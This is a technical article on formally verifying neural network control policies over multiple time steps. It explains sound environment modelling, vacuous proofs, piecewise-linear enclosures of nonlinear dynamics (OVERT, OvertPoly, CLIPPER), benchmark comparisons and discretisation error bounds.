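# Modelling the environment soundly when verifying a neural network policy over many steps

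## What a multi-step query assumes about the environment

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that proves mathematical statements about what programs and machines can do. Some of the networks it studies are controllers that repeatedly choose an action, such as how fast to send data over an Internet connection, how much torque to apply to a robot's joint or which course an aircraft should take. Engineers test such controllers in simulation before deploying them. Tests can expose failures, but they cover only finitely many situations, while a proof can cover every situation in a stated set, even an infinite one.

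Each action a controller takes changes the situation it faces next, so a proof that it stays safe over several steps has to describe its surroundings as well as its neural network. The network is easy to describe because its weights are in a file. For the surroundings, somebody has to write an environment model, which is a set of formulas for how the machine moves, what its sensors report, and how much wind, friction or traffic may disturb it. If the model leaves out something the real surroundings can do, the machine may be unsafe even if every line of the proof is correct.

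### The k-step formula

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a common way of training controllers by trial and reward. The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the system at one moment. The *observation* $o$ is what the controller receives, which may be the whole state, part of it, or a noisy measurement. The *action* $u$ is what the controller sends back, and the *policy* $\pi$ is the trained network that turns observations into actions. Most policies in this field are ReLU networks, in which each inner unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

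A system whose state is a single number can show how a query works. Let $x$ be the deviation of some quantity from its target, and let the policy be $u=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which subtracts half of any positive deviation and leaves negative ones unchanged. The next state is $x'=x+u+w$, where $w$ is a disturbance that the policy does not control. The initial state can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Any state after the initial one is bad if $x\ge 0.7$.

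Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, present whiRL, a verifier for policies in computer networks, and build its queries from three predicates: $I(x)$ is true of the possible initial states, $B(x)$ of the bad states, and the transition relation $T(x,x')$ of every pair in which $x'$ may follow $x$. A query over $k$ steps then asks whether a violating trajectory exists:

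$$\exists x_0,\dots,x_k:\quad I(x_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{t=0}^{k-1}T(x_t,x_{t+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{t=1}^{k}B(x_t)$$

The formula is satisfied when the start is permitted, every move is permitted, and at least one later state is bad. (whiRL also counts a bad initial state as a violation; the version above leaves it out because the example may begin above 0.7.) The policy is part of $T$. $T(x,x')$ holds if there are an observation $o$ and an action $u$ such that the sensors may report $o$ in state $x$, $u=\pi(o)$, and the dynamics may carry $x$ to $x'$ under $u$. A $k$-step query therefore contains $k$ copies of the network, which whiRL places side by side as one large network and links with constraints. The disturbance also gets a separate copy at each step. Sharing a single $w$ across all steps would make the query smaller but leave out every trajectory on which the disturbance changes.

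A solver returns either SAT with a violating trajectory, or UNSAT. Suppose the model restricts $w$ to $|w|\le 0.1$. For a start between 0 and 1, the next state is $0.5x_0+w$, which is at most 0.6. The upper bound then falls to 0.4, 0.3 and so on towards 0.2, and the query is UNSAT for every $k$.

In this example, a line of arithmetic answers the query for every $k$. In general, an UNSAT answer covers only the $k$ steps in the query. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which describes whiRL's successor, addresses this limit with k-induction. This method checks short stretches of trajectory that begin in an arbitrary state, whether or not the system can reach that state from the start. One step is enough in the example, because from any state below 0.7 the next state is below 0.45, so a system that is safe after its first step stays safe at every later step.

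### Why UNSAT carries over, and when it does not

The solver's proof is about formulas. The result carries over to the real system if every state in which the system can start satisfies $I$, the environment model permits every observation that the real sensors can produce in each state, the model permits every move that the real system can make, and $B$ marks every state that is actually bad.

Any real run that reaches a bad state within $k$ steps is a solution of the query, which makes the query SAT. The run's initial state satisfies $I$. At each step, the real observation is permitted, the deployed network computes the same action from it as the copy in the query, and the real move is permitted, so $T(x_t,x_{t+1})$ is true. $B$ is true at some step. So if the solver correctly returns UNSAT, no such run exists.

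The argument does not depend on how likely any disturbance is. It requires all the inclusions to hold and the deployed policy to be the one in the query. Eliyahu and colleagues note that some of the systems they examined contain hand-written checks that override the network. A proof about the whole system would have to include these checks in the transition relation.

Suppose the disturbance in the deployed system reaches 0.25. From $x_0=1$ the state can then go to $0.5+0.25=0.75$, which is bad, even though the solver made no error. If the disturbance reached only 0.15, the next state would be at most 0.65 and nothing would go wrong, but the proof still wouldn't apply, because it covers only disturbances up to 0.1.

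*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) states that a model is a sound abstraction if each trajectory of the system has a path in the model that matches it at every step. Because the paper deals with systems whose equations are unknown, the match holds only with a stated level of confidence, as does any safety claim that relies on it.

The argument works for properties that every run must satisfy, such as "every run stays below 0.7" or "every run reaches the goal". *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) proves both kinds using sets that contain all the states the system can be in at each step, and perhaps more. Every run is safe if none of these sets touches the unsafe region, and every run reaches the goal if one of the sets lies entirely inside it.

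Properties of the form "some run exists" do not transfer from the model to the real system. Suppose the model permits $|w|\le 0.3$ while the real disturbance stays within 0.1, and we want to know whether the state can drop from 1 to 0.3 in a single step. It can in the model, with $w=-0.2$, but the real state can drop no lower than 0.4. Adding behaviour to a model can only make such a property easier to satisfy, so a run found in a model that permits more than the real system does is no evidence that the real system has such a run. Showing that a vehicle *can* recover from a skid therefore requires a different kind of model from showing that it never skids.

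### Over-approximation, under-approximation and fitted models

An over-approximation allows every behaviour of the system it represents, and possibly more. It is the usual choice when the exact transition relation is unknown or too complicated to write down. In such cases, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately make $T$ permissive. If $T(x,x')$ is false, $x'$ cannot follow $x$, but if it is true, $x'$ may or may not be able to follow $x$.

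A model that allows more behaviour than the real system can cause false alarms. With $|w|\le 0.3$ in the model, the solver can return the start $x_0=1$, the disturbance $w=0.3$ and the bad state 0.8. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the real state goes no higher than 0.6, and the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it is a violating trajectory of the model that the system cannot produce. Refinement, which tightens the model without excluding real behaviour, may remove it. A loose bound does not always cause a false alarm, however. In the example, any bound on $|w|$ below 0.2 gives UNSAT, so an engineer who believes the true bound is 0.1 can nearly double it and keep the proof.

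An under-approximation contains only real behaviour, though perhaps not all of it, so any violation found in it is real. Setting $w=0$ gives an under-approximation, and so does a batch of recorded runs. Akinwande and colleagues use sampling this way on twelve benchmark problems, four of which have specifications that do not hold. A sampled trajectory that enters the unsafe region shows that the safety requirement fails. If no sample enters that region, the unsampled behaviour remains unchecked.

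Many engineering models are curves or second neural networks fitted to data. They approximate the system, but they can both miss some of its behaviours and include behaviours it doesn't have. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, a method for verifying policies in nonlinear systems, point out that several earlier verification efforts used such models, and that finding no counterexample in the fitted model then supports no sound claim about the original system.

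Suppose a fitted model puts $w$ between $-0.2$ and $0.05$ when its true range is $-0.1$ to $0.1$. The fitted model then reaches at most 0.55 in the first step. If the limit were 0.58 instead of 0.7, the solver would report UNSAT even though the real system could reach 0.6. The opposite error is also possible. If the query asked whether one step can take the state to $-0.15$, the solver would report SAT even though the real system cannot go below $-0.1$. A better average fit does not fix this, but an error bound that holds for every state and action in the query does. Widening the fit by such a bound makes it an over-approximation again, and most of the work then goes into justifying the bound.

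| Model | UNSAT | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | No violation in the real system within $k$ steps | A candidate violation, possibly spurious |
| Under-approximation | No violation among the behaviours in the model; others remain open | A real violation |
| Plain approximation | No guarantee about the real system | A candidate violation, possibly spurious |

### Why solvers want linear constraints

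The argument so far does not restrict the formulas in $I$, $T$ and $B$. Eliyahu and colleagues nevertheless advise users to keep to linear and piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or" and "not", because almost all verifiers available to them accepted only such constraints.

Once a solver fixes whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, that ReLU becomes a linear equation. If the environment constraints are also linear, fixing every ReLU leaves only linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine whether they have a solution. In the example with $k=1$, if the ReLU is active, then $x_1=0.5x_0+w$. Adding half of $x_0\le 1$ to $w\le 0.1$ gives $x_1\le 0.6$, which contradicts $x_1\ge 0.7$. If the ReLU is inactive, then $x_0\le 0$ and $x_1=x_0+w\le 0.1$, which also contradicts $x_1\ge 0.7$.

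The multipliers, one half and one in the active case, are a proof that anyone can check by hand. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes similar certificates for full-sized queries, each consisting of a tree of case splits with a vector of multipliers at each leaf. These certificates guard against faulty solvers, which are a real concern. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that Edoardo Manino proposed to catch them. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as ReLU networks, so the right verdicts are known in advance.

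Case splitting also makes long horizons slow to verify. Eliyahu and colleagues estimate the worst case at about $2^n$ for a network of $n$ units and $2^{kn}$ for $k$ copies. They suggest starting with a small $k$ and raising it as time permits.

A sine or a product of two variables in the dynamics breaks the scheme, since the inequalities that remain after all the splits are no longer linear. One remedy is to bound the nonlinear function above and below with piecewise-linear functions. Another is to use a solver for general nonlinear arithmetic, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, judge that these solvers typically scale poorly. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts a wide range of nonlinear operations. It replaces each one with linear bounds over a box of inputs and cuts the box into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose, so it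 still relies on linear constraints but generates them automatically. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

Of the twelve benchmark problems used by Akinwande and colleagues, two older tools that translate everything into mixed-integer linear programs could accept only four, mostly because they require ReLU policies. The new solver, CLIPPER, combines piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics with the bounding technique of Li and colleagues. It accepted all twelve problems and solved ten, failing on a quadrotor problem and a spacecraft docking problem.

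### Proofs about nothing

It is easy to make mistakes when turning physical knowledge into long lists of inequalities, and hard to spot them afterwards. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that users of VNN-LIB, a common file format for such queries, can hardly tell whether what they wrote is correct. A constraint that permits too much will at worst produce a spurious counterexample, which somebody will look into, but one that forbids too much can make a proof succeed when it should fail, so nobody is prompted to look for the mistake.

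Suppose a modeller has already entered $|w|\le 0.1$ and adds $w\ge 0.2$ to note that larger disturbances may occur. No number satisfies both constraints, so the transition relation is false for every pair of states, the model has no trajectories, and every query is UNSAT. The system provably stays below 0.7, but only in the sense that it also provably stays below $-5$, even under a policy that pushes the state upwards. Such a proof is vacuous. It does not contradict the transfer argument, because an empty model does not include the real system, but the solver's answer does not indicate that the model is empty.

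Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, observes that most tools give a counterexample when a specification fails but no further information when it passes. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by IBM researchers that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, always because of a real fault in the design, the specification or the environment. That rate may not hold for neural policies, but careful reading can miss vacuity in any field. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a formalised theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals whose hypotheses contradicted each other, even though its translation back into ordinary mathematics had passed as faithful.

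Before searching for a bad trajectory, the modeller can check that the model allows any trajectory at all by deleting the clause with $B$ from the formula and running the solver. With the mistaken constraint, the solver returns UNSAT, which shows that something is wrong. Without that constraint, it returns a harmless trajectory, such as $x_0=0.4$, $w=0$, $x_1=0.2$. The trajectory should have the full length $k$, since a contradiction may arise only at a later step. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation of a commercial verification tool, describes the same test in another form. The tool appends the assertion "false" to each rule, and if that assertion passes, no input reaches the end of the rule.

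Certora warns that this check is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose the mistaken constraint in the example is "if $x>0.5$, then $w\ge 0.2$". Trajectories still exist, so the check passes, but they all start at 0.5 or below, and the query no longer covers the starts that could cause trouble. A modeller can catch the mistake by asking for a trajectory from each part of the initial set, or by entering recorded runs of the real system as fixed values and requiring SAT for each.

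Other modelling errors leave at least one trajectory from every start but still determine the query's result regardless of the policy. A modeller might declare that $x$ lies between $-1$ and 0.65 after the start, perhaps because a sensor has that range. No trajectory can then reach 0.7. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel (2007), in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, call this an environment guarantee, meaning that the property would hold with any other component in the policy's place. In their example, a modelling bug means that a traffic light's sensor never registers a car, so the rule "a waiting car eventually gets a green light" holds for every possible controller.

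The corresponding test for a neural query is to delete the copies of the network and let the solver choose $u$ freely from the policy's output range, here $-0.5$ to 0. In the correct model, $u=0$ takes the state from 1 to as much as 1.1 and the answer becomes SAT, so the proof did depend on the policy. With the false limit of 0.65, the answer stays UNSAT, so that proof did not depend on the policy. The test takes little compute because it contains no network. When Chechik and colleagues applied their own method to a published model of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system of airliners, they found that several essential properties held because of the environment alone. An earlier study had already analysed some of these properties with an environment model that was too simple.

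## Pendulum, cruise control and unicycle: enclosing nonlinear motion between straight lines

The equations of motion for a pendulum or a simplified car are known from physics, but their sines, squares and products are hard to express as linear constraints. OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, replaces each curve with two chains of straight line segments, one on or above the curve and the other on or below it. The solver may pick any value between the chains, so the model includes all the behaviour the equations allow and a little more.

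Their running example is an inverted pendulum, a weight on a rigid rod with a motor at the pivot. Let $\theta$ be the angle from upright, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque that the policy chooses. In the benchmark version, one step of 0.1 seconds is

$$\theta'=\theta+0.1\,\omega,\qquad \omega'=\omega+0.1\,(2\sin\theta+8u).$$

Only the sine needs an enclosure, since everything else is already linear.

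### Rewriting the dynamics as one-variable curves

Other plants, as control engineers call the systems under control, mix several operations in one formula. OVERT gives the result of each operation its own variable. The function $f=\sin(x^2+y-\log z)$, for instance, becomes

$$v_1=x^2,\quad v_2=v_1+y,\quad v_3=\log z,\quad v_4=v_2-v_3,\quad f=\sin v_4.$$

These five equations have the same solutions as the original formula, so this step is exact. Each remaining nonlinear equation has a single input, so its graph is a curve in the plane.

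Products take more work. A car with speed $a$ and heading $\theta$ moves sideways and forwards at rates that contain $a\cos\theta$, and a product of two unknowns is not a curve in one variable. OVERT uses the identity $ab=\exp(\log a+\log b)$, which holds only for positive numbers, whereas a speed or a cosine may be zero or negative. It therefore shifts and rescales each factor until its range runs from $\xi$ to $1+\xi$, where $\xi$ is a small positive constant. If $a=a_0+r\tilde a$ and $b=b_0+s\tilde b$, with $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ in the new range, then

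$$ab=a_0b_0+a_0s\,\tilde b+b_0r\,\tilde a+rs\exp(\log\tilde a+\log\tilde b).$$

All terms but the last are constant or linear. The last contains two logarithms and an exponential, so a single product requires three enclosures, and the errors from enclosing the logarithms propagate through the exponential.

### Chords above, tangents below

Take $v=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The curve bends upwards, so a chord between two of its points lies above it and a tangent lies below it. With a cut at 0.5, the two chords are $0.5x$ and $1.5x-0.5$. The tangents at 0.25 and 0.75 are $0.5x-0.0625$ and $1.5x-0.5625$. The enclosure is then

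$$0.5x-0.0625\le v\le 0.5x\quad(0\le x\le 0.5),$$
$$1.5x-0.5625\le v\le 1.5x-0.5\quad(0.5\le x\le 1).$$

On each half the two lines are parallel and 0.0625 apart, so neither is farther than that from the curve. The chords reach this largest gap at 0.25 and 0.75, and the tangents reach it at 0, 0.5 and 1. With $n$ equal pieces the largest gap is $1/(4n^2)$, which is 0.0025 for ten pieces. For other smooth curves, a chord over a piece of width $h$ differs from the curve by at most $h^2/8$ times the largest magnitude of the second derivative on that piece.

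Equal pieces suit $x^2$ because its curvature is constant. For other curves, OVERT moves the cuts to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For a chain of chords, it places each cut where the slope of the curve equals the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring cuts. Sidrane and colleagues derive this condition by setting a derivative to zero. They do not prove that the result is a minimum, although it has always looked like one in practice. A badly placed cut would loosen the bound but not make it wrong, since every chord of an upward-bending curve lies above the curve. OVERT also moves each finished bound outwards by a small margin to guard against rounding errors.

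OVERT describes these bounds as "optimally tight", but this is subject to a restriction. A sine bends upwards on some stretches and downwards on others, and OVERT makes the bounds join up by forcing them to touch the curve at both ends of each stretch. For $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, this puts tangents at 0 and 1, which leave a maximum gap of 0.25. Adding a third tangent at 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.0625, which two tangents could achieve without the restriction.

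An enclosure gap that looks harmless in one step can matter after two. An example is the plant $x'=x+u+0.5x^2$ with the previous section's policy, $u=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and a start between 0.5 and 0.75. The state stays positive, so the true motion is $x'=0.5x+0.5x^2$, which reaches at most 0.656 after one step and 0.543 after two. Under the two-piece enclosure, the solver may set the square of 0.75 to 0.625 instead of 0.5625, which takes the state to 0.6875. At the second step it may set the square of 0.6875 to 0.531, which takes the state to 0.609. This exceeds the true maximum by 0.066, of which about 0.037 is the first step's error amplified by the dynamics and 0.029 is error added in the second step. If the state must be below 0.6 after two steps, the solver returns a spurious counterexample. With four pieces, the bound falls to 0.551 and the proof succeeds.

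More generally, if the closed loop multiplies differences by at most $L$ per step and each step adds an error of at most $g$, the excess after $k$ steps is at most $g(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})$. When $L$ is above 1, a long horizon requires far finer enclosures than a short one.

### One mixed-integer program for the whole trajectory

OVERT passes the result to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1 encodes the choice inside a ReLU. If the input $a$ is known to lie between $l<0$ and $h>0$, then $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ becomes

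$$y\ge a,\quad y\ge 0,\quad y\le a-l(1-z),\quad y\le hz.$$

These constraints force $y=a$ when $z=1$ and $y=0$ when $z=0$. The encoding is exact as long as $l$ and $h$ are correct. If the assumed range were too narrow, the constraints would exclude inputs that occur, making the model unsound.

The chains of line segments go in the same way once OVERT has written them with maximum and minimum. For $x^2$ with a cut at 0.5, the upper chain is

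$$0.25\max(0,\min(2x,\,2-2x))+\max(0,\,2x-1).$$

The first term is a tent that peaks at the cut, and its coefficient is the height of the chain there. More segments mean more 0-or-1 variables, but Sidrane and colleagues found that the variables from the network slowed the solver far more than those from the dynamics. So they could use enough segments to keep the relative error of each bound below 2% in all their experiments.

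Once the enclosures and the network are encoded as constraints, OVERT copies the constraints for each time step and can use them in two ways. It can add the violation of the property as a constraint and check whether any solution remains, as in the previous section. Or it can minimise and maximise each state variable at a chosen step, which takes two optimisations per variable and gives a box that contains every reachable state. OVERT sets the sides of this box using the solver's proved bounds on the optima rather than the best solutions found, so that the box doesn't leave out any reachable state.

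### Why boxes grow, and how unrolling prevents it

The way to cover many steps with the least computation is to compute such a box after each step and use it as the initial set for the next. However, this loses the dependencies between variables, because a box records only the range of each variable.

Suppose two variables $p$ and $q$ each range from $-1$ to 1 and follow the linear rule $p'=(p+q)/2$, $q'=(p-q)/2$. After one step, $p'$ and $q'$ can each take any value from $-1$ to 1, but not independently, because $p'=1$ requires $p=q=1$, which makes $q'=0$. After two steps, $p''=(p'+q')/2=p/2$, so the true range has halved. A verifier that encloses the set in a box after the first step includes the corner $p'=q'=1$, which no trajectory reaches, and from there it gets $p''=1$. The true range keeps halving every two steps, but the boxes never shrink. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping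 effect. Tighter bounds on curves can't remove it, because it occurs even when the rule is linear.

Sidrane and colleagues' remedy, which they call symbolic, keeps the equations of all steps in one program and computes a box only at the end. The solver can then substitute one step into the next and find $p''=p/2$. But the program grows with every step and soon becomes too large. Their hybrid-symbolic method runs the symbolic computation over a stretch of, say, ten steps, boxes the result and starts again from that box. Within each stretch, it still computes quick one-step boxes, because OVERT needs a range for each variable before it can draw lines around a curve.

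On a pendulum policy with two hidden layers of 50 units, boxing at every step took less than four minutes but produced sets too loose to prove the property. The hybrid method, with boxes from symbolic runs at steps 10, 20 and 25, proved it in just under twelve minutes.

### What OVERT proved

In the comparison with other tools, a smaller policy with two hidden layers of 25 units had to keep the pendulum's angle above $-0.2167$ radians, about $-12.4$ degrees, for 25 steps. OVERT proved this in 99 seconds by computing reachable sets and in 77 seconds by searching directly for a violation. dReal, a solver for general nonlinear arithmetic, reached the 12-hour limit. NNV, which also computes reachable sets, finished in 483 seconds, but its sets were too loose to prove the property.

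Another benchmark was TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside that acts as the motor. For 15 steps, OVERT took 232 seconds with reachable sets and 79 seconds with the direct search, while dReal took about three and a half hours. NNV had split its set into nearly two million pieces by step 8 and ran out of time. Sidrane and colleagues had to add discrete-time support to NNV themselves, so these runs may understate its performance.

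The direct search helped most on the largest TORA network, which has three hidden layers of 100 units, cutting the time from more than 18 hours to under 9 minutes. The advantage of reachable sets is that they can be computed once and used to answer several questions. For a car that should reach a goal near the origin within ten steps, the sets never touched the goal, which proves that no trajectory gets there in time. This is unsurprising, because the car starts more than ten units away at a speed of about 1.5 and has only two seconds to get there.

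The adaptive cruise control benchmark has six state variables and runs for 55 steps. A lead car brakes, and the policy must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own car's speed. The only nonlinear terms are small drag forces proportional to the square of each car's speed. OVERT proved the property in less than 15 minutes. On this benchmark, the hybrid method was only modestly tighter than plain boxes.

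Fixing the lead car's acceleration command at $-2$ limits the proof in this benchmark more than any enclosure does. The proof covers only one braking manoeuvre and leaves out a driver who brakes harder, or who brakes, speeds up and brakes again. A modeller could replace the constant with a nondeterministic input, a new variable at each step that the solver may set to any value in a stated range. The proof would then have to cover every braking pattern within that range, but the property might no longer hold.

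### Enclosing functions of several variables

Handling products through logarithms takes a lot of computation. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Polyhedral Enclosures* by enclosing a function such as $a\cos\theta$ directly over the plane of its two inputs. They lay a grid over the inputs and compute a lower and an upper value at each grid point by bounding the one-variable parts of the function with OVERT's chords and tangents and combining the results algebraically. They then divide the grid cells into triangles and, over each triangle, join the lower values with one flat surface and the upper values with another. The enclosure is the space between the lower and upper surfaces. The method covers any function with bounded slope that is built from trigonometric functions, exponentials, logarithms and similar functions by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

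In several dimensions, bounds that are correct at the grid points can still fail between them. For example, if the only grid points on the unit square are its four corners, the product $xy$ is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other corners. If the cut runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the flat surfaces through these values form $\min(x,y)$, which lies above the product by up to 0.25. If it runs along the other diagonal, they form $\max(0,x+y-1)$, which lies below the product by up to 0.25. The rule for cutting cells permits both diagonals, so the definition of an enclosure requires the bounds to hold for every permitted cut. Raising the upper values by 0.25 and lowering the lower values by 0.25 is enough in this example. With $n$ by $n$ cells the necessary margin is $1/(4n^2)$, the same as the gap for $x^2$, but the number of cells grows as the square of $n$, and faster still for functions of more variables.

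The unicycle benchmark shows how much time polyhedral enclosures can save. It models a car with two position coordinates, a heading $\theta$ and a speed $a$. The position coordinates change at the rates $a\cos\theta$ and $a\sin\theta$. Within 50 steps, a policy with one hidden layer of 500 units has to bring the car from around $(9.5,-4.5)$ to a small region around the origin, almost at rest. In a later comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, OvertPoly, which uses polyhedral enclosures, took 3,941 seconds on this benchmark, while OVERT's own tool took 16,348. On cruise control, the times were 12 and 111 seconds.

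*Polyhedral Enclosures* also reports better performance than CORA, a long-established tool from the Technical University of Munich that propagates sets through the dynamics and the network without integer variables. The later comparison used a 2026 release of CORA, which finished the unicycle in 13.3 seconds. CORA was slower than OvertPoly on only one of the four problems that OvertPoly supports, cruise control.

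### CLIPPER: cutting states and neurons in one search

CLIPPER, a 2026 solver by Akinwande and colleagues, keeps the grid-based enclosures and drops the mixed-integer program. It first replaces each enclosure with a single linear bound below and another above. For the two-piece enclosure of $x^2$ and a slope of 1, these are the lines $x-0.3125$ and $x$, five times as far apart as before. Modern network verifiers already compute bounds of this form for each layer. CLIPPER can therefore pass linear bounds through the dynamics and the policy at all steps together, run on a graphics card, and handle any common type of network unit.

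When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It can split the range of a state variable at a grid line. In the example, a split at 0.5 lets each half have its own slope, and the lines are again 0.0625 apart. It can also split on whether the input of a ReLU is positive or negative. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound, and makes the most promising one. Ordinary network verifiers split only the inputs and the neurons, whereas CLIPPER can also split the state at an intermediate step. It then recomputes the boxes for all later steps in each half. With the same number of pieces, splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 times smaller by volume on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on a rigid-body rotation problem, and took 15 to 25% longer.

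CLIPPER never split a neuron in these experiments. Only seven of the unicycle policy's 500 units had inputs that could take either sign during the first pass, and nearly all the looseness in the bounds came from the dynamics. The results therefore support the search over states, but the joint search over states and neurons still needs testing on networks that are harder to bound relative to their plants.

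The single flat bound also loses precision. Akinwande and colleagues tried the older method, which splits $a\cos\theta$ into simpler operations and bounds each separately. After 15 steps of the unicycle, without any cuts, the resulting set was 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long to compute. CLIPPER uses quick, loose bounds and uses the time saved to make more cuts.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems, covering nine different systems, from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. CLIPPER solved ten of them. The property holds in eight of the twelve problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. The property fails in the other four, and CLIPPER computed reachable sets for all four. CORA solved eight problems, and immrax, a tool based on interval arithmetic, solved seven. The table gives the times in seconds for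 the six certified problems.

| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERT's tool | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 10.0 | inconclusive |
| TORA 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 6.1 | inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | 20.0 | 2.4 |
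| Navigation 1 | 865.1 | 265.1 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation 2 | 105.5 | 7.4 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation problems, in which a robot drives around an obstacle. Its final set was also the smallest on six of the twelve problems, while CLIPPER's was the smallest on two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping, because CLIPPER returns each reachable set as a box, and the set rotates when the vehicle turns. CORA uses shapes that can rotate with the set.

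These results come from reruns by CLIPPER's developers, not from the competition itself. The developers checked every tool's settings against those its own team had used, and made one exception for cruise control, where CORA crashed with its original setting. They also had to adapt the problems, because the originals are in continuous time and CLIPPER works in time steps.

### A proof about the discretised plant

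A real pendulum moves continuously, but the equations at the start of this section advance it in steps of length $\delta$. They come from forward Euler integration, $x'=x+\delta f(x,u)$, which assumes that the rate of change at the beginning of a step stays the same until the end. OVERT, OvertPoly and CLIPPER enclose this formula soundly, but the formula is itself a plain approximation of the motion, in the sense of the previous section, and can err in either direction. Sidrane and colleagues caution that the discretised and continuous systems are fundamentally different.

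The difference can be large, as the first TORA problem shows. Every state variable has to stay between $-2$ and 2 for 20 seconds, and CORA has proved that this holds for the continuous plant. Akinwande and colleagues list a time step of 1 second for this problem. With that step, Euler's formula takes a cart from position 0.65 and velocity $-0.65$ to positions 0, $-1.33$ and $-2.65$, so the cart leaves the safe region at the third step. The same happens from every permitted start, and the policy cannot prevent it because the motor's torque takes more than three steps to affect the cart's position. The continuous cart swings back on its spring, whereas Euler's formula adds energy to a spring at every step. CLIPPER and four other tools nevertheless certified the discretised problem, so either the runs used a finer step than listed or the certificates are wrong. A finer step is more likely, because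 five tools agree.

An error bound would close the gap. Suppose the policy updates $u$ every $\delta$ seconds and holds it constant in between, while the plant follows $\dot x=f(x,u)$. By Taylor's theorem, each state variable satisfies

$$x_i(t+\delta)=x_i(t)+\delta f_i(x(t),u)+\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\,\ddot x_i(s)$$

at some moment $s$ within the step. If $|\ddot x_i|\le M_i$ throughout the step, Euler's formula is off by at most $\delta^2M_i/2$. The modeller can add a disturbance $e_i$ with $|e_i|\le\delta^2M_i/2$ to each equation, with a fresh copy at each step. The transition relation then permits every move that the continuous plant can make from one sample to the next, and an UNSAT answer carries over to the sampled states.

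The plant must also be safe between samples. Every moment lies within $\delta/2$ of a sample, so if $|\dot x_i|\le V_i$, variable $i$ is never more than $\delta V_i/2$ from its value at the nearest sample. Widening the unsafe region by this much in each variable accounts for motion between samples. A property such as "the car reaches the goal at some moment" needs no margin, because reaching the goal at a sample is enough.

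For the competition's pendulum, with $\delta=0.05$, the error bound for the angle depends on the acceleration $2\sin\theta+8u$. If the torque stays within $\pm1$, the acceleration is at most 10 and the angle may be off by 0.0125 at every step. Over 20 steps, that error is large for a property that requires the angle to stay between 0 and 1 radian. A better formula helps more than a shorter step. The model already includes the acceleration at the start of the step, so the modeller can add the term $\frac{\delta^2}{2}(2\sin\theta+8u)$ to the equation for the angle. The remaining error depends on the third derivative of the angle and is at most about 0.00004 per step if the angular velocity is at most 1.

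The CLIPPER benchmarks contain no such terms. The pendulum model has no disturbance, and the unicycle model has only an acceleration error, bounded by $10^{-4}$, which affects only the speed. Euler's formula also gives the wrong position for the car whenever it turns or changes speed during a step.

### Tools that enclose continuous motion

A bound such as $M_i$ must hold everywhere the plant goes during the step, but that region is unknown until the motion has been computed. Continuous-time tools therefore choose a candidate box $B$ and check whether the starting set stays inside $B$ when moved for any time up to $\delta$ at any rate that occurs in $B$. If it does, the real trajectory cannot leave $B$ during the step, so bounds on its derivatives over $B$ are valid.

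JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach build on this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that provably contains the difference between the polynomial and the true motion. The polynomial limits wrapping because it preserves the variables' dependence on the initial state. It also covers the whole step, including the moments between samples. To run CROWN-Reach on the Euler plants, Akinwande and colleagues had to remove the guessed box and the part of the interval that accounts for the continuous flow.

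CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between $-1$ and 1. In the example with $p$ and $q$, this gives $p'=(\alpha+\beta)/2$ and $q'=(\alpha-\beta)/2$ with shared factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the next step gives $p''=\alpha/2$ without any wrapping. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of factors, so they can describe curved sets. For the plant, CORA replaces the dynamics near the current set with a linear or polynomial approximation and adds a bound on the error.

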